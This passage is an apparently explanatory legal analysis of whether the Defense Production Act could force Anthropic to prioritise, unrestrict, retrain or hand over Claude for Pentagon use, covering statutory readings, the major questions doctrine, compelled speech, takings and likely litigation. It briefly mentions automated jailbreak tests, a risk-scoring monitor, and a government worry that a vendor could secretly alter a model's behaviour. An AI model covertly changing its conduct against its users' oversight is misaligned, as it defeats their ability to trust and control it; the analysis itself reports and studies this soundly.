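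If the Pentagon instead wanted 95 clusters for 1 September, Anthropic would have to reject a DO order and offer the earliest date it could meet, because filling the order on time would take five clusters from the other agency. If the order were rated DX, Anthropic would have to accept it and take those five clusters. The Pentagon cannot ask for extra clusters as a precaution, because the regulation forbids using a rated order to get more than the buyer needs or to get it sooner than necessary.

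If Anthropic rents some of its clusters from a cloud company and needs more, it has to place its own order with the DO-C9 rating, and the cloud company's customers with unrated orders may have to wait too. If Anthropic later finds that it will miss the 1 September deadline, it must tell the Pentagon immediately, explain why and give a new date. A business that loses service because of the order cannot collect damages from Anthropic.

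Almost nobody disputes that the government can issue priority orders. The Act's text plainly allows them, and the company sells a product it already makes at its normal price. Rozenshtein calls priority access the Act's "workhorse" and considers the authority well established. Commerce received one public comment on the changes to the regulation it proposed in 2010, and none on its proposals of January 2014 and February 2024.

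Commerce also expects a rated order to cost the supplier little, because income from the government's order should roughly replace income from the order it displaces. That estimate leaves out the cost to the displaced customers. In the example, the businesses that lose 20 clusters bear most of the cost and cannot recover damages from Anthropic.

Anthropic would have had little reason to fight such an order in February. It was willing to keep supplying Claude to the military on the existing terms, and the order would have left both restrictions in the contract.

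## Whether the Act can compel a product the company does not sell

A priority order gets the government a company's existing product sooner. Whether the government can also demand something the company has never sold depends on the other two powers in section 101(a), compelled acceptance and the allocation power. Almost five years before the dispute with Anthropic, James Baker, a former military appeals judge, concluded in *A DPA for the 21st Century* (2021) that lawyers can read the section either way.

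### What the two powers add to priority

The U.S. Code's *Priority in contracts and orders* lets the President compel "any person he finds to be capable" of performing a defense order to accept it, and lets him allocate "materials, services, and facilities". Suppose a company makes diesel generators and has a full order book. Under the priority power, the government can make the company build the Army's generators before anyone else's. Under compelled acceptance, it can make the company take an Army order it has turned down. Under the allocation power, it can require the company to reserve half of October's output for military bases. In each case, the company makes the same generators as before. The dispute is over whether the government could also make the company design and build a generator for submarines, on the grounds that its engineers are capable of it.

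Commerce's rules for the allocation power, in the Code of Federal Regulations' *Allocation Actions*, provide for three kinds of order:

- A set-aside makes a company reserve capacity for rated orders that the government expects to place.
- An allotment caps how much of something can go to a particular use.
- A directive makes a company do something or stop doing it, such as cutting production of an item or diverting materials from one purpose to another.

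None of the rules' examples involves making something new. Commerce also has to spread allocation orders fairly among suppliers, which suggests that it had whole industries in mind rather than a single company. A company that receives an allocation order has none of the optional grounds for refusal that apply to rated orders, and must comply as far as it can. It also may not respond by changing its earlier terms. Commerce therefore seems to see allocation as a way to control where goods go, not to rewrite a supplier's contracts.

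### The extra findings for the civilian market

Section 101(b) sets the stricter test for controlling civilian distribution. The president must find that the material is scarce and that meeting defense needs would otherwise disrupt civilian supply badly enough to cause "appreciable hardship".

This test dates from 1953, when Congress kept the Title I powers for defense production but generally ended their use in the civilian market. For goods under Commerce's control, the commerce secretary has to make the findings in writing and send them through two White House advisers to the president for approval.

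Presidents have met the test easily. In March 2020, President Trump made the findings in a single sentence for all health and medical resources needed against Covid-19, and he let the health secretary add other resources. He did the same for meat and poultry that April, and President Biden did it for infant formula ingredients in May 2022.

The section 101(b) findings matter little for new products, because they concern a material that civilians already buy and that is running short. A company that has never made a product has no civilian distribution of it to control. An order for such a product would probably fall outside section 101(b), but the government would still have to show that section 101(a) allows it.

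### The case for a broad reading

The broad reading relies on the word "capable". Congress made the test whether a company can do the work, though it could easily have required that the company already sell the product. A truck maker that has never built an ambulance is probably capable of building one. The president also decides himself whether a company is capable, so a court might be reluctant to second-guess him.

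One reply is that "capable" limits which companies the president can choose, while other words limit what he can make them do. He can compel a company to accept an order only to give that order priority, and the company must perform it "in preference to other contracts or orders". Both requirements seem to assume that the company already has customers waiting for the product. If it has never made the product, there are no other orders for the government's to go ahead of. FEMA's *Emergency Management Priorities and Allocations System* (2020) fits this view, because it sorts the section's powers into "priorities" and "allocations", with no separate category for compelled acceptance. The government could answer that any new project competes with a company's other work for the same engineers and machines, so its order can still take priority over that work.

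The allocation power, which has no such link to priority, is more useful to the government. Its phrase "upon such conditions" and the mention of development in the U.S. Code's definition of services might together let the president direct a company's development work toward a new product, as long as he had designated the technology essential to national defense.

This is the best textual argument for the broad reading, but it has two problems. First, to allocate usually means to share out what already exists, so a condition on an allocation would govern who gets it and how. Second, many defense contractors sell research and development as a service, and Congress may have included development in the definition only so that the government could give those contracts priority. Practice during the Korean War does not help resolve the question, because Congress did not add services to the allocation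 power until 1991.

Supporters of the broad reading can also cite agencies' descriptions of the law. According to Baker, statements on the websites of FEMA and its parent, the Department of Homeland Security, seemed to require companies to accept new contracts even for products they do not ordinarily make. He thought President Obama's 2012 order suggested the same, because it delegates the power "to require acceptance and priority performance of contracts".

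Agencies differ on when a supplier may refuse an order. According to FEMA's *Information for Contractors About Priority Rated Orders*, businesses may reject an order for "an item not supplied or for a service not performed". Commerce, whose rule would cover AI, uses the same wording. The Agriculture and Transportation Departments' rules in the Code of Federal Regulations are stricter for services. Under those rules, suppliers may refuse only a service "not capable of being performed", so a company that could do the work but never has would have to accept.

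Commerce's rule contains one good argument for the government. Commerce reserved the right to overrule a supplier that refuses an order because it does not supply the item. That reservation would be pointless if Commerce believed the Act never let it order such an item. But the same reservation covers every optional ground for refusal, so Commerce may not have considered this one specifically.

### The case for a narrow reading

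Baker said that if Congress intends the Act to make companies accept contracts for products they do not ordinarily supply, "it ought to be clearly stated in the law". Rozenshtein cites this to support the view that the text does not go that far. But Baker was advising Congress to clear up an ambiguity, and he did not claim that the Act lacked this power.

In one respect, Baker's doubts went further than Rozenshtein's summary suggests. He thought section 101 clearly lets the government prioritize existing contracts, but he was unsure whether the government could use it to make a company accept any new contract, even for its usual product. The section refers to performance "under" contracts or orders, which suggests an existing contract. The later word "acceptance" could cover any new order, or only new orders under an existing contract.

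The government probably wins that argument. A company does not need to accept a contract it already has, so "acceptance" most naturally covers new ones. The Commerce Department's regulation has also long required suppliers to take new rated orders. New products are a harder case. Baker wrote that requiring a company to make something it does not ordinarily make would give more substance to the US Chamber of Commerce's fears of "commandeering" and nationalization.

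The structure of the Act also supports the narrow reading. Congress wrote Title III to get industry to produce things it does not yet produce, by paying companies rather than ordering them. Before using Title III, the president normally has to determine that industry "cannot or will not" provide the needed capacity in a reasonable time without this help. If he could order a reluctant company to make a new product under Title I, he would have much less need for a program that pays companies to do it. Under the broad reading, Title III would still be needed where no company was yet able to make the product. But the words "will not" suggest that Congress expected to pay at least some companies that were able to do the work but unwilling.

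Liability raises a similar problem. Baker argues that the Act's protection from damages does not cover tort claims, meaning lawsuits over injuries, and notes that the risk is greater when a company makes something unfamiliar or relies on new technology. During the pandemic, some companies reportedly waited to enter the respiratory protection market until Congress had expressly covered those products under a separate liability law. If Congress had meant the Act to force companies into unfamiliar work, it would probably have said more about who pays for injuries from the product.

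Finally, the allocation power has rarely been used since the Korean War. Baker found only one use in that time, the designation of civilian aircraft for a contingency, though Rozenshtein also counts the redirection of medical supplies during the pandemic. Baker describes the Biden administration's work on vaccine supplies as "soft" allocation, meaning that it used priority orders to steer materials where it wanted them. On either account, the government was redirecting existing products. Baker suggests that the power's breadth may have made presidents hesitant to use it.

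On the text alone, whether the Act can compel a new product is a close question. The narrow reading is slightly stronger for the power to compel acceptance of orders, because the Act ties that power to priority, and the broad reading is stronger for the allocation power. Long disuse does not change what the statute means, but it matters more if a court applies the major questions doctrine.

### The major questions doctrine and the tariff decision

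The major questions doctrine is a rule for interpreting statutes. It requires "clear congressional authorization" when the executive branch claims a power of extraordinary breadth or of great economic or political significance, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Supreme Court Rules Against Tariffs Imposed Under the International Emergency Economic Powers* (2026). Courts are especially suspicious when an agency claims to find a sweeping new power in an old law. In 2023, for example, the Supreme Court held that a law letting the education secretary "waive or modify" student loan rules did not let him cancel $430 billion in debt.

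On 20 February 2026, four days before Hegseth met Amodei, the Court struck down tariffs that Trump had imposed under the International Emergency Economic Powers Act of 1977. That law lets the president "regulate" imports during a declared emergency but does not mention tariffs. Rozenshtein, writing the following week, described the Court as having used the major questions doctrine to reach this result. In fact, the doctrine did not have a majority. In the U.S. Supreme Court's *Learning Resources, Inc. v. Trump* (2026), the nine justices split into three groups:

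| Justices | Did the law allow the tariffs? | View of the doctrine |
|---|---|---|
| Roberts, Gorsuch, Barrett | No | Applied it |
| Kagan, Sotomayor, Jackson | No | Thought it unnecessary |
| Kavanaugh, Thomas, Alito | Yes | Thought the law was clear enough to satisfy it |

Only Gorsuch and Barrett joined the parts of Chief Justice Roberts's tariff opinion that rely on the major questions doctrine, as The Regulatory Review's *The Tariff Case and the Major Questions Doctrine* (2026) confirms. Those parts are therefore not binding precedent. The doctrine itself is still good law because earlier majorities applied it, including in the student loan case.

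Roberts's reasoning would still help a company that resisted an order for a new product. He rejected an exception for emergency laws and repeated an earlier justice's warning that emergency powers "tend to kindle emergencies". He also found it telling that no president had used the 1977 law to impose tariffs in almost half a century. The Act is older than that law, and the government has rarely, if ever, used it to compel a new product.

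An order to one company would less obviously raise a major question. The government had claimed that the tariffs would cut the national deficit by $4 trillion, while the Pentagon's award to Anthropic was capped at $200 million. But Roberts also considered how much power the president was claiming. A power to make any capable company produce anything the president considers appropriate for defense would be enormous, even if he first used it on a single supplier.

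Because the Defense Production Act concerns national security, the tariff decision does not show that five justices would apply the doctrine to it. Roberts refused to exempt tariffs because the Constitution gives Congress alone the power to impose them in peacetime, and he left open how the doctrine applies to other powers that affect foreign affairs. Kavanaugh argued in dissent that Congress often means to give the president flexibility in this area. The government could say that equipping the military is much closer to the president's own constitutional role than taxing imports is.

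Kagan's group could also be receptive to the government's argument. Gorsuch complained in a concurrence that its members had read broad statutes generously in earlier cases, including a statute that let the Environmental Protection Agency set the "best system of emission reduction". If they read "upon such conditions" the same way, the allocation power would be very wide.

### Whether the Act's wording is clear enough

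The usual reply to the major questions argument is that Congress wrote the Defense Production Act to let the government compel businesses. Rozenshtein calls it "an explicit economic-direction statute". Section 101(a) explicitly grants the power to make a company accept an order, so nobody has to infer that power from a vague verb like "regulate".

The binding part of the tariff decision gives this reply some support. Six justices contrasted the 1977 law with an older trade law, Section 232, which lets the president take whatever action "he deems necessary" to adjust imports. They wrote that the 1977 law had no such "sweeping, discretion-conferring language". The Defense Production Act's allocation power extends as far as the president "shall deem necessary or appropriate", which is nearly the same wording as Section 232's and slightly broader.

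This comparison has limits. The justices' second reason for treating Section 232 differently was that it expressly mentions duties. Section 101(a) expressly mentions accepting orders and allocating services, but not designing new products. The 1977 law also expressly authorizes compulsion, letting the president "direct and compel" certain transactions involving foreign property. The majority still rejected the tariffs, which it considered "different in kind, not degree" from the powers Congress had listed. A company could similarly argue that inventing a product is different in kind from delivering one.

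The reply is therefore strong for orders close to what the Act describes, but weakens as demands become more unusual. Rozenshtein similarly thinks a demand becomes harder to defend under the doctrine the further it moves from priority access to existing products.

### What past cases show

The best precedent for the broad reading comes from the pandemic. In spring 2020, Trump invoked the Act, "ostensibly" (Baker's word) to compel businesses to make ventilators and protective equipment. General Motors and Ford, which do not ordinarily make medical devices, took on ventilator production by partnering with companies that do.

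This shows that carmakers can help make ventilators, but it offers little evidence on whether the government can force them to. Baker writes that officials seem to have resolved such issues case by case during the pandemic, and he cites no court ruling on them. It is also unclear whether the president could find a company "capable" on its own if it can make a product only with another firm's designs and expertise. In a similar case, Merck made Johnson & Johnson's Covid-19 vaccine under license in 2021, and the Biden administration used the Act to prioritize the necessary supplies.

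Most uses of the Act during the pandemic were less ambitious. The Trump administration sought N95 masks from 3M, which already made them. In the second half of 2020, it gave contracts priority 18 times so that makers of vaccines and treatments could get raw materials.

The meatpacking order of 28 April 2020 was more coercive in tone. Covid-19 outbreaks had closed or slowed a number of plants, and some states had ordered closures. According to the order, losing one large beef plant could mean more than 10 million fewer servings in a day. Trump gave the agriculture secretary the Act's priority and allocation powers over food and told him to ensure that processors stayed open, consistent with federal health and safety guidance.

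The order did not require anyone to make a new product, since meatpackers already packed meat. It is relevant to the phrase "upon such conditions". Baker asks whether that phrase could let a president override health and safety rules. He points out that when Congress wants a law to override others, it usually writes "notwithstanding any other law". The allocation power has no such wording. Baker is also unsure whether the order kept the plants open.

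The California energy orders of 2001 are also of limited use as a precedent for how far section 101(a) extends. Baker attributes them to section 101(c), a separate power over energy supplies that requires its own findings. The orders involved ordinary gas and electricity, which the suppliers were already selling.

Court decisions offer little guidance. Baker found a "surprising lack of litigation" under the Act outside its rules on foreign investment, with most of the leading cases dating from the 1950s. The Pentagon alone places about 300,000 rated orders a year, but most probably go to contractors who want the business and have no reason to sue. Neither Baker nor Rozenshtein cites a decision on whether Title I can compel a product that a company does not make.

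Baker expected that to change if the government used the Act on AI companies. He predicted arguments that an order fell outside "national defense", that it broke the Act's own requirements, and that it violated the First, Fourth or Fifth Amendment. He also expected the argument that some of the Act's powers had lapsed through disuse. That argument is probably the weakest, because Congress has renewed the Act more than 50 times.

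## Four possible orders to Anthropic and how each would fare

The government never published a draft order against Anthropic, and accounts of the February meeting differ on what an order would have required. The four orders in this table are therefore hypothetical, listed from the mildest demand to the most drastic.

| Hypothetical order | What Anthropic would have to do | Main power | Who would probably win |
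|---|---|---|---|
| Priority | Serve the Pentagon first, with the same Claude on the same terms | Priority power | The government |
| Unrestricted use | Supply the same Claude without the two usage restrictions | Allocation power | Too close to call |
| Retraining | Train a Claude that no longer refuses the disputed tasks | Compelled acceptance | Anthropic |
| Weights | Hand over the model's weights for the Pentagon to modify | Allocation power | Anthropic, with less certainty |

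### The contract and the training

Anthropic restricts ordinary users of Claude through the model's training, live safeguards and a usage policy. The safeguards on Claude Gov, the military version, cannot block anything, so an order aimed at it would have to change the contract, the training or both.

Anthropic cannot see what military users ask Claude, so the contract depends on the Pentagon to follow the two usage restrictions. If an officer broke one, Anthropic would probably learn of it from news reports.

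For its commercial models, Anthropic writes a "constitution" of about 30,000 words describing the values it wants Claude to have. Claude uses the document to produce training material, including sample conversations, answers that fit those values, and rankings of possible answers. Training on this material changes the model's weights, so there is no separate list of rules for an engineer to delete. *The First Amendment Argument Anthropic Didn’t Make* (2026), by Doğa Özden, then a law student at Cornell, cites independent tests in which the commercial Claude Sonnet 4.6 broke its constitution only 2% of the time under sustained automated attempts to trick it.

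Anthropic also cannot patch a deployed model as it could ordinary software. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California found that the company has to train a new model to replace the old one completely. The Pentagon and the cloud providers then test the new model before anyone uses it in operations.

Suppose an analyst asks Claude Gov to turn purchased phone-location records into a map of where a million Americans go each day. The February contract forbids this, but the model might do it anyway. If the Pentagon gets the restriction deleted, the analyst will be allowed to ask, but the model might still refuse. If Anthropic instead retrains the model and keeps the contract, Claude will make the map, but the contract will still forbid the Pentagon from asking for it.

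### The same Claude on the same terms, served first

Under a priority order, the Pentagon would give its Claude contracts a priority rating, which would move it ahead of Anthropic's other customers. This is the ordinary use of Title I.

The government would almost certainly win, and Anthropic could argue only about details. It could offer a later delivery date if it lacked the servers, or object that the Pentagon was ordering more than it needed. It could also cite James Baker's doubt about whether Title I covers new contracts, but that would not help with contracts it already had.

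This order would have been useless to Hegseth on 24 February because it left both usage restrictions in place. It became more relevant three days later, when he announced that Anthropic would keep serving the Pentagon for up to six months while the military changed suppliers. Trump threatened "major civil and criminal consequences" if the company was unhelpful during that period. If Anthropic had tried to leave early, a priority order would have been the government's safest way to keep Claude running, but Amodei had already offered to help with the switch.

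### The same Claude without the two usage restrictions

Rozenshtein thought the Pentagon most likely wanted this order. It would rest mainly on the allocation power.

The government's best argument is that the order would change only the contract and leave the product, Claude's weights and abilities, the same. The court's finding that the military usage policy is "purely contractual" supports this. Anthropic had stressed its lack of technical control to show that it could not sabotage a deployed model. That helped it against the supply-chain-risk designation, but in a case under the Act it would make the usage restrictions look less like part of the product.

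Anthropic would reply that the restrictions are part of its product and that it offers Claude to nobody without them. The best support for this reply is its usage policy, which lists uses "for which Claude has not been developed or is not ready". Similarly, a buyer who demands a crane without its load limit is asking for a machine the maker never designed, even though the limit is only words on a plate. The argument works well for autonomous weapons, which Anthropic says Claude cannot handle reliably. It works less well for surveillance, where Anthropic worries mostly about how capable AI has become, although Amodei had told the Pentagon that Claude might collect more information about Americans than its user intended.

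The experts disagreed about this order. Charlie Bullock thought neither side's argument was "a slam dunk". Rozenshtein agreed the question was open but thought the breadth of the allocation power "arguably tilts in the government's direction". Joel Dodge was much more confident that the government would lose. He told the Associated Press that using the Act this way "seems very out of bounds under the text of the law". He was speaking about the threat in general, which could have meant new contract terms or a changed model, and his comment fits a changed model better. The words "upon such conditions" give the government a real textual argument for imposing new contract terms, even though no president has used them to rewrite a supplier's usage policy.

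The outcome might depend on who signed the order. If Trump issued it himself and relied directly on the statute, the government would probably have a slight advantage. If Commerce issued it under its existing rules, Anthropic would have the advantage, because those rules reserve allocation for shortages and similar disruptions and generally let a supplier keep its usual terms.

The Pentagon's supporters mostly defended its authority over the military, and did so in the fight over the supply-chain-risk designation. The America First Policy Institute, a think tank aligned with Trump, filed the only outside brief supporting the government in the D.C. Circuit, a federal appeals court. The institute argued that a vendor's ability to "withhold, alter, or condition access" to critical technology can create a risk even if the vendor intends no sabotage, according to *AFPI Responds to Federal Court’s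 Ruling*. Acting Attorney General Todd Blanche wrote that the military "needs full access to Anthropic's models" if it builds them into sensitive systems, MeriTalk reported.

Both statements would help Trump justify a finding that unrestricted access was "appropriate to promote the national defense", though he could easily make that finding without them. Neither statement shows that the Act lets him change a supplier's terms, and Blanche's "if" leaves the Pentagon the option of using another company's model.

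### What unrestricted use would change in practice

An unrestricted-use order would release the Pentagon from its promises not to use Claude for mass surveillance or autonomous warfare. Anthropic could no longer sue for breach of contract or end the contract if it learned of either use. If the order also covered contractors, companies like Palantir would be free of the restrictions too.

These changes matter even though Anthropic cannot watch what the Pentagon does. Large organizations employ lawyers to check whether a project breaks a contract, and those lawyers would no longer have reason to stop one on these two grounds. The Pentagon probably would not have fought over the clause for months if it had planned to ignore it.

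The order would not change the model, so if Claude Gov refused to help pick targets before the order, it would still refuse afterward. The monitor would keep recording its risk scores, and surveillance law and the Pentagon's own weapons policies would still apply. The order also would not make Claude more reliable. A commander who put it in charge of a weapon would be using a model that Anthropic says it never trained or tested for that job.

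The government later acknowledged part of this problem in a court filing. It said it was concerned that, "regardless of" the Pentagon's contractual rights, Anthropic could secretly alter a model in advance to reflect its own moral judgments. A better contract would not satisfy an official who believed this. Lawfare, previewing a hearing in the case, described the concern as being about "undisclosed guardrails" in the company's products.

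Hegseth wanted new models within 30 days of their public release, but an order for the Claude of February 2026 would cover only a model that soon went out of date. The government could write the order to cover every later version. Demanding models that Anthropic had not yet made would, however, weaken the government's argument that it only wants an existing product on different terms.

### A retrained Claude

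A retraining order would require Anthropic to produce a version of Claude that no longer refused surveillance or weapons tasks. This order best fits the threat to force the company to "tailor its model to the military's needs", which Axios reported and Reason's *Pentagon to Anthropic* (2026) quoted. The government would need to use its power of compelled acceptance or, failing that, its allocation power.

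Rozenshtein notes that the government could describe retraining as the "development" of a critical technology item, which the Act counts as a service.

The Pentagon may have a better argument based on Anthropic's own history. The company trained Claude Gov to refuse less when handling classified material. When the commercial Claude refused some of the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention's prompts, Anthropic worked with the government and outside partners to fix the problem. Because Anthropic already adapts Claude for government customers, the Pentagon could say it was ordering more of a familiar service, which the company was plainly "capable" of providing.

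Anthropic would reply that the result would be a new product. The court's finding that Anthropic must train a new model to replace a deployed one directly supports this. Andrew Lee, Jason Loring and Graham Ryan, lawyers at Jones Walker, go further in *The Compulsion Paradox and the Pentagon-Anthropic Spat* (2026). They write that removing trained safety behavior produces "a fundamentally different system", which may behave unpredictably when lives are at stake.

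That is too strong as a general claim, because Anthropic reduced some refusals in Claude Gov and the military still praises the model. It is more convincing for autonomous weapons, where Anthropic would have to stop the model from refusing and would also need new training data, new tests and some way of knowing when the model was reliable enough. A surveillance version might need less work, since a model that can summarize intelligence reports can probably summarize records of Americans too.

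Enforcing the order would also be difficult. The Act does not let the government force individual engineers to stay and do the work, and some would probably quit. The Pentagon could test whether the new model still refused a set of sample requests, but would find it harder to tell whether an unwilling supplier had done the job well. Judge Neomi Rao of the D.C. Circuit called AI "a fundamental black box" during arguments over the supply-chain-risk designation, according to Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label*. Her colleague Gregory Katsas worried that the model "might not work in ways the government wants it to work", and forced retraining would probably make that worry worse.

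Anthropic would probably win on the statute. Rozenshtein thinks retraining a model looks much more like making a new product than changing its terms does, and he doubts that courts would accept the "development" argument, especially if they applied the major questions doctrine. The argument from Claude Gov makes the case closer than it first appears, but it depends on treating all custom training as one service, and a company that offers one kind of custom training does not necessarily offer every kind.

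### How the Apple cases compare

The closest precedent comes from 2015 and 2016, when the FBI tried to make Apple help unlock iPhones. After a mass shooting in San Bernardino, California, a magistrate judge ordered Apple to write software that would disable the protections against passcode guessing on a shooter's iPhone. Apple fought the order, estimating that the work would take six to ten people two to four weeks. The FBI then found another way into the phone and dropped the case, so no higher court ruled on the order.

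In a drug case in Brooklyn, another magistrate judge refused the government's request. He concluded that the government wanted the court to "give it authority that Congress chose not to confer".

Both requests relied on the All Writs Act, a 1789 law that lets federal courts issue orders needed to carry out their work. It fills procedural gaps, such as when a court has issued a search warrant and needs someone's help to execute it. The act does not mention making companies produce anything, so the government had to argue that this general power included compelling software development. The Defense Production Act, by contrast, expressly lets the president require companies to accept and perform contracts. Rozenshtein therefore thinks the government would have a stronger legal basis against Anthropic than the FBI had against Apple.

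The government would also have a procedural advantage. Officials can issue an order under the Defense Production Act themselves, and the company has to go to court to stop it, whereas under the All Writs Act the government had to persuade a judge before Apple had any duty to act.

The Apple cases still help Anthropic in one way, by showing that judges may hesitate to make a company build something at odds with its product, even when the government has an urgent reason and the job is fairly small. Apple's engineers would have spent a few weeks on software for one phone, whereas Anthropic would have to retrain a large model for an open-ended range of military uses.

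### The compelled-speech argument

Apple also argued that forcing it to write code would violate the First Amendment, but no court decided the point. Anthropic could make a similar argument about training, which its supporters have based on two recent Supreme Court cases.

In *Moody v. NetChoice* (2024), which concerned state laws limiting how social media companies moderate posts, the Supreme Court recognized that some algorithmic curation is protected expression. *Does the First Amendment protect Anthropic from Hegseth*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, argues that if a platform expresses itself by choosing which posts to remove, Anthropic may express itself by building safeguards into Claude against mass surveillance and AI-controlled weapons. Forcing the company to remove those safeguards might then be compelled speech.

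The comparison is weak in places. A social media company chooses which speech to show its users, but a model's refusal to steer a drone is not obviously speech. Several justices in *Moody* also doubted how far the principle goes. Justice Amy Coney Barrett, for example, suggested that the answer might change if an AI tool made a platform's decisions instead of people.

Özden avoids some of these problems by focusing on how Anthropic makes the model rather than on what the model produces. The argument relies on *303 Creative v. Elenis* (2023), in which the Supreme Court held that Colorado could not make a web designer create wedding websites for same-sex couples. Özden argues that Anthropic expresses its values first when it writes Claude's constitution and again when its researchers train the model on it. The researchers must judge, for example, whether the model refuses too often and when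 to stop training before it becomes preachy. A retraining order would force them to put values they reject into a new work.

Özden's argument is better than the one from *Moody*, but it has several problems:

- **What counts as expressive.** In *303 Creative*, both sides had agreed that the websites were expressive, so the Court never had to say what makes a product expressive. Anthropic would have to prove this about a model.
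- **What the Pentagon wanted.** Özden assumes that Anthropic could satisfy the Pentagon only by rewriting Claude's constitution. The August ruling points the other way, since the disputed restrictions were contract terms. The argument therefore does little against an unrestricted-use order, under which Anthropic would train nothing.
- **Which constitution applies.** Anthropic's published constitution covers its general-access models, and the company says some specialized models do not fully fit it. A court would need to know how Anthropic trained Claude Gov.
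- **Who would hear the message.** Wedding guests read a wedding website, but only cleared personnel would use a classified model, and they would know that the Pentagon had ordered it. In 2006 the Supreme Court let Congress require law schools to host military recruiters, partly because nobody would mistake the recruiters' views for the schools'.

Özden also raises an objection about AI regulation in general. If training is protected speech, a law against training civilian robots to kill people would have to pass strict scrutiny, the hardest test in constitutional law. Özden answers that lawmakers could ban robots from killing without saying how companies must train them. A company could then comply by adding a physical safety mechanism or a software filter. This is a good answer for robots, but some harmful behavior may be hard to prevent except through training. Özden also warns that if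 training were not protected speech, Congress could require every AI model to support the sitting president's policies.

If a court accepted that retraining was compelled speech, the government could still point to national defense as an interest of the highest order. It would then have to explain why it needed Anthropic's speech in particular, and Hegseth's remark about his many other vendors would seriously weaken that explanation.

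The First Amendment therefore gives Anthropic a serious but uncertain second argument against retraining. A court might never reach it, because judges usually avoid constitutional questions when they can decide a case on the statute.

### Handing over the weights

The government could avoid relying on unwilling engineers by asking for the weights and doing the retraining itself. Military systems already run copies of Claude that Anthropic cannot reach, but the Pentagon's engineers may not be able to open and edit the files. This order would therefore have to provide both usable weights and permission to change them.

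The government would rely on the allocation power, which covers "materials" as well as services. The Act's definition of materials includes products and technical information needed to use them. The government could argue that the model weights already exist, so nobody would have to create anything.

This order would also weaken the First Amendment argument, because the Pentagon's staff would choose the model's new values. Özden notes that civil liberties organizations, including the Electronic Frontier Foundation, based their brief for Anthropic on the theory that the First Amendment protects a model's outputs. Özden writes that under this theory, the Pentagon could arguably have used the Act to make Anthropic retrain Claude and hand over the weights, because the outputs would no longer be Anthropic's speech once someone else was running the model. Under Özden's own theory, forced retraining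 would still be unconstitutional, but a transfer of existing weights would be much easier to defend.

Anthropic's best reply is that this order would seize its property. The company lets customers use its models but does not sell the right to take them apart and rebuild them. If the power to allocate materials let the president take whatever he wanted, Congress would hardly have needed Title II, the requisition power it let expire in 1953.

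The Supreme Court's steel seizure case, *Youngstown Sheet & Tube v. Sawyer* (1952), supports this reply. President Truman had taken over most of the country's steel mills during the Korean War to prevent a strike. The Court ruled that he had no authority to do so. It noted the government's admission that it had not met the conditions of the laws that allowed seizures, including the Defense Production Act. A president today would have even less support from the Act. Lee and colleagues also think a demand for Claude without its built-in controls raises questions under *Youngstown*.

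Much would depend on the order's wording. An order for permanent ownership of the weights would look like a requisition, while one for temporary use of a single model, on secure systems and for a named defense program, would look more like an allocation with conditions. Anthropic would probably defeat either order, but the temporary one would be a closer case.

### Compensation for the weights

The Fifth Amendment requires the government to pay "just compensation" when it takes private property for public use. In *Ruckelshaus v. Monsanto* (1984), the Supreme Court held that trade secrets can count as property for this purpose. Model weights are probably trade secrets, since their value depends largely on competitors not having them.

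The government could argue that it had taken very little, because Anthropic would keep its own copy of the weights and go on selling Claude. That argument would be stronger if the Pentagon kept the weights secret and used them only for defense. It would fail if the Pentagon gave them to a rival AI company for retraining, because a trade secret loses much of its value once a competitor has it.

The amount of compensation would be hard to settle. It is usually fair market value, but leading AI companies do not normally sell the weights of their best closed models, so there are few comparable sales. The Pentagon's award of up to $200 million was for prototypes and help with using AI, so it is a poor guide to the value of a model that serves the company's whole commercial business.

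A takings claim would also be a poor way to stop the order. When the government takes property under a valid law, the owner can normally sue for money but cannot block the taking. Anthropic would therefore do better to argue that the Act does not authorize the transfer, which was how the steel companies won in 1952. Compensation would matter mainly if that argument failed.

Investors have reason to care about an order for the weights because it would give the government a copy of Anthropic's main asset, though it would fall short of nationalizing the company. Anthropic's October prospectus, published before selling shares to the public, includes possible nationalization among its political risks, according to Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic’s S-1 risk factors include human extinction*.

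### How a lawsuit would probably go

Almost everyone expected a lawsuit if the government issued an order. Turner, a lawyer at McCarter & English, called the scenario "unprecedented" in the firm's *Can the Pentagon force an AI company to loosen its guardrails?* and said that action against Anthropic would "almost certainly trigger a raft of downstream litigation".

Refusing outright could bring criminal penalties, so Bullock and Rozenshtein expected Anthropic to comply under protest and seek a temporary restraining order, which would keep things as they are until the judge could hold a fuller hearing.

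Complying under protest would be much safer for some orders than for others. Anthropic could serve the Pentagon first, or suspend two sentences of a contract, and reverse either step if it won. It could also begin retraining during the case, because the work would take time and it could withhold the finished model. Handing over the weights would be much harder to undo, because a court can order the Pentagon to delete its copies but cannot easily check that every copy is gone or make people forget what they learned from them. Anthropic would therefore have to get a ruling before it delivered the weights.

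To win a restraining order, Anthropic would have to show that it would probably win the case and that waiting would cause harm that money could not repair. The judge would also weigh the harm to each side and the public interest. With an unrestricted-use order, Anthropic fears that the Pentagon will use Claude for surveillance or autonomous weapons, but it cannot see whether that is happening. It would probably have to argue that losing control over its terms was itself the harm. Anthropic could more easily show irreparable harm from forced retraining, because courts generally treat even a brief violation of free speech as irreparable.

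The litigation over the supply-chain-risk designation suggests that courts might rule within weeks and reach different results. Anthropic sued in the Northern District of California on 9 March and won a preliminary injunction on 26 March. It asked the D.C. Circuit for an emergency stay on 11 March, and the court refused on 8 April. The court weighed a "relatively contained risk of financial harm to a single private company" against judges managing how the Pentagon gets "vital AI technology during an active military conflict", according to Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*.

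That comparison would be worrying for Anthropic in a case under the Act, which exists to get the military things it needs. But part of the court's reasoning would not apply. NTD's *Federal Appeals Court Allows Pentagon to Designate Anthropic as a Supply-Chain Risk* reported that the court also objected that a stay would make the government "prolong its dealings with an unwanted vendor". With an order under the Act, the government would be insisting on the relationship, and Anthropic would be asking a judge to let it refuse.

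Anthropic could probably choose a more favorable court, too. One of the two designation laws required the company to bring its challenge in the D.C. Circuit, but a suit over an order under the Act could begin in a federal district court, most likely in Northern California, with any appeal going to the Ninth Circuit. The California court ruled mostly for Anthropic on the designation in August, while the D.C. Circuit upheld the designation in September by a divided vote. On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit to rehear the case, and the request was still pending in November.

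The March injunction left the government free to take any lawful action that had been open to it on 27 February, before the designation, so it did not rule out an order under the Act. If the government had issued an unrestricted-use order that spring and Anthropic had failed to get it paused, the Pentagon could have used Claude without the two restrictions until a court ruled in full. That could have taken months, as the California court took until 27 August to decide the designation case.

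## How the threat figured in the collapse of the talks

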